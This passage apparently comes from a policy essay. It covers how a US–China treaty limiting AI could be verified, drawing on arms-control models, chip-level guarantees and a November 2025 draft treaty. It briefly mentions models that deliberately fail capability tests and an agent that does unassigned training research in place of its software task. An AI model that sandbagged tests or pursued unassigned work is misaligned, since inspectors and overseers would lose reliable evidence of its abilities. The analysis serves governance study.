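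For a performance test, inspectors need to know they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, then checking that the developer deploys the same code and weights. Early versions of this technology exist, though they are probably not secure enough to resist a government. The technology also can't make a weak test stronger or show that a developer hasn't trained the model to fail the test.

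Deployment is the hardest measure to check. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, as Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), and governments don't want to give up the valuable civilian ones. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. The harm often depends on what someone does with a model's output after the computation. An operator that keeps a model's weights in one secure data centre can monitor requests there, but nobody can do this for a model whose weights anyone can download.

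### What an inspection gives away

Even if inspectors could verify a limit, a government might not let them in. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but what they reveal may also help its rival attack it or build better weapons.

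In their model, a state complies if cheating would cost it at least as much as it could expect to gain. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit the cheater would lose from the deal, G is its gain if arming succeeds, and k is the cost of arming. The cheater loses S whether it succeeds or gets caught, because a successful new weapon becomes obvious.

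With invented values of 5 for S, 15 for G and 0.5 for k, monitoring must catch at least 38% of attempts if the chance of success is 20%, and 71% if it is 30%. A developer can finish a forbidden training run in about three months, so an AI agreement would probably need monitoring that is fast and reliable.

τ also has an upper limit, above which inspections reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more monitoring than this. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the parties could let inspectors go anywhere.

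Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had no weapons of mass destruction by the 2003 invasion but had obstructed the most intrusive inspections for fear that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Coe and Vaynman selected these cases themselves, so the cases don't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. But the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

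The trade-off should be mildest for chips. Satellites already show where the largest data centres are, and an inspector can count chips without reading what is on them. The trade-off would be worse at military sites, and China would have more to hide than the United States at civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed state more than an open one, because inspectors may discover things that the press would already have reported in an open state. In China, they might learn which companies bought smuggled chips.

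Checking a limit on training compute often means revealing the secrets a lab wants to protect. An inspector who repeats a training job needs the code and data that a rival would most like to copy, whereas a missile inspector may only see something valuable by chance. American labs have more unpublished methods, so they would probably lose more. A cluster guarded by both countries could repeat the job and report only whether the result matched, but the parties would have to build it and agree that it was secure.

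Performance tests raise a similar problem. Testing whether a restricted model can break into a power grid would show the other government how good its rival's cyberweapons are.

### Seven ways to preserve a balance

Aarne and Petrie list seven ways to stop AI from upsetting the balance of power. Several rely on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology that would place a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could report what the chip had done or block forbidden work.

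A cap on inputs, such as model size, training data or FLOP, would be relatively feasible, but better algorithms would erode it. The country with more chips could also search for those algorithms faster. A cap on all data-centre compute would need only good tracking of the chip supply chain, but Aarne and Petrie claim only that such a cap would reduce some of the feedback between better AI and faster research.

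A cap on tested capability would restrain the leader more directly. But it would require tests that developers could not defeat, which Aarne and Petrie consider quite difficult to achieve. Even under the cap, the country with more chips or more efficient models could use AI more widely in its economy and armed forces.

Shared access would let the leader keep building, as long as others could use the result. The secure processors could run a shared model without letting anyone copy its weights, and the owner might charge a market price for its use. But the processors could not easily enforce the sharing unless a trusted third party held the model. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that governments would have to enforce the sharing by ordinary political means.

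A mutual veto would let each side disable much of the other's AI compute by refusing to renew the chips' operating licences. The side behind in AI could threaten to do this to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Using the veto would stop hospitals' AI along with frontier training. A veto on particular training runs would do less damage but be harder to implement.

A joint project would put all frontier development in one shared organization. Both countries would still have to check that nobody was building a frontier model elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie call such a project a significant political ask.

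The last option limits military forces to roughly their present size and places no limit on AI. Countries could count drones, for example, without any special hardware, although an owner might quickly convert civilian drones to military use. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that the limit would be enough if one country's economy and technology moved far ahead. AI could improve strategy, hacking or persuasion without any new weapons.

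Only the capability cap, shared access and the joint project would deal directly with better algorithms. But they depend on tests, trust or political will that don't yet exist, so the two compute caps look more practical despite their gaps.

### The November 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is the most detailed attempt to combine several limits. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The parties would limit training, supervise chips and restrict research until it was safe to continue, which might take decades.

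The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could use up to another 10^23 FLOP to train models that existed before the agreement.

This closes some of the gaps in a simple training cap. The definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings. It doesn't seem to include generating synthetic data, because that doesn't change a model's parameters.

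Each country would also have 120 days to put every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents in declared and monitored facilities. The chips could keep running existing models, but the operator would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not determine.

The limit of 16 H100s fits the training thresholds. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled in a year, the same chips could then take eight months to train a model as good as one that needs 10^24 FLOP today. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, training across scattered sites, and more efficient chips.

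Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a trained model can do. They chose to limit compute because a developer can calculate it before training, while nobody can confidently predict the model's abilities that early. A test of the finished model might also come too late, because nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted. Barnett points out that developers make many copies of a model during training, and that the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte.

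The draft uses capability tests to supplement its threshold on training compute. Its technical body could ask for copies of a model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The tests would also show how capable models trained below 10^24 FLOP had become, and so whether the threshold needed to be lowered.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would control the rules, and each member would have a veto. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

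The same rule weakens the inspections. If one country suspected that there was a secret training site in the other, an inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so the suspected country could block it. The accusing country would probably treat a refusal as evidence, but it would not get to see the site. Removing the suspected country's vote would be a simple fix, although both governments may be unwilling to give up control over inspections on their own territory.

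Some of the American lead might last for years under the draft. American companies own most of the best models already in use, and new models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would probably be weaker than these at first. The draft sets no cap on either country's stock of chips, so the United States would still have several times as many as China to run its models, though a council decision could limit chip production.

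### Policing research

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They include restrictions in their treaty because a cap on compute alone would still let models improve through better algorithms. A technical body would divide the restricted work into banned research and research that its staff could monitor. The treaty would allow work on specific applications, such as medicine or robotics.

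The line between general and applied research would be hard to draw, because a method that saves memory when training a medical model also saves memory when training any large model. A broad ban would stop useful work, but companies could get around a narrow one by describing general research as applied.

The number of people to watch depends on which research matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The governments could interview them, follow their employment and place auditors in some companies. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and an important idea can come from a small group with little hardware. The transformer's inventors, for example, trained their models on one machine with eight chips.

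AI systems could make the problem worse. Barnett warns that bans on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research itself. The draft allows existing models to keep running, so inspectors would need to detect when an agent assigned to write ordinary software was instead looking for a better training method.

The draft also faces legal and political objections. It would forbid people to publish or teach banned research. In 1979 the US government tried to stop an American magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban violates the First Amendment. A government could also use lists of researchers and records of their jobs to control them for other reasons. Scher and colleagues concede that states could abuse these powers, but argue that a superintelligence controlled by a few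 people would be a greater danger to freedom.

The restrictions would affect the two countries differently. A ban on better chips and manufacturing methods would stop China's progress while Huawei was still far behind Nvidia, and China could buy chipmaking machines only if Washington agreed. Beijing would have good reason to see the restrictions as the current export controls written into a treaty.

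American labs would instead object to revealing their methods. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body would pass everything it received to both governments. An American lab with an unpublished method would have to reveal it or stop using it in such runs. Chinese labs publish more of their methods, so they would have less to lose. A secret state programme would also probably be easier to hide in China, where journalists and courts have less freedom to expose one.

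### Three repairs for better algorithms

The parties could lower the training threshold as algorithms improved, but they would also have to lower the number of chips that anyone could own without supervision. If efficiency tripled every year, the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then need to monitor individual chips. Lowering the thresholds could therefore work for a few years, but a longer agreement would also need algorithmic progress to slow.

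Adding capability tests to the compute limit would help with models that are unusually good for their size. A developer would stay below the cap and submit the model for testing during training and before release. If the model did worryingly well, the parties could stop that run and reconsider the cap. This seems the most useful of the three repairs, since the cap would still limit a model that deliberately failed its tests. Combining the two would not fix the flaws in the tests, and the parties would need to agree beforehand on which results were worrying.

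A cap on training runs would limit how capable new models could be. An agreement could add a cap on each country's chip stock, which would limit the experiments and agents that the country could run. The stock cap would do little to prevent cheating on the training cap, because a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 0.02% of the American stock.

Inspectors could connect the two caps by controlling how data centres link their chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything outside. The slow links could carry answers to users but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security.

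At 40% of peak speed, a group of 128 H100s would take more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP on its own, but only about seven months to reach 10^24. The method therefore works much better for a cap of 10^25 FLOP. Better techniques for training over slow links would make the method less effective, and the groups could still generate synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning.

### Who gains from delay

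Each repair requires later decisions, and what happens before those decisions are made can matter as much as who votes on them. The table applies the draft's voting rules.

| Decision | Who must agree | Until they agree | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the training threshold | Both governments, beyond the first 30 days | The higher threshold applies | The country whose methods improve faster |
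| Approve a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both countries | The run can't start | The country with better existing models |
| Add a training method to the approved list | The technical body, with a veto for each government | Large runs can't use it | The country that does better with the old methods |
| Limit chip production | Both governments | Production continues | The country that adds chips faster |
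| Sell chipmaking machines to China | Both governments | No sale | The United States |

The United States now has better models than China and is adding more chips, so delay on approvals, production and machine sales would favour it. It is less clear who would gain from a late cut in the threshold, because American labs can run more experiments but Chinese labs have been quick to copy what works.

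If the parties added a stock cap, they would also have to agree on any change to the unit used to count chips. Counting in H100-equivalents leaves out gains in inference performance, which favours buyers of the newest Nvidia chips. Washington would therefore gain from keeping this unit, and Beijing would want the treaty to set a date for revising it.

The parties could reverse the rule for thresholds, so that the cap fell every year unless both voted to keep it. A country that benefited from a loose cap could then no longer veto cuts to it. But if progress slowed, a country with better existing models could insist on further cuts that stopped its rival from training harmless new ones.

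Rules built into the chips would be harder to abandon but also harder to correct. In one version Aarne and Petrie describe, the secure processors would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating countries had digitally signed them. No government could suddenly rewrite the rules for its own chips. But if one country secretly found a way around the rules, it might be able to block the fix by refusing to sign it, and so remain the only country free of them.
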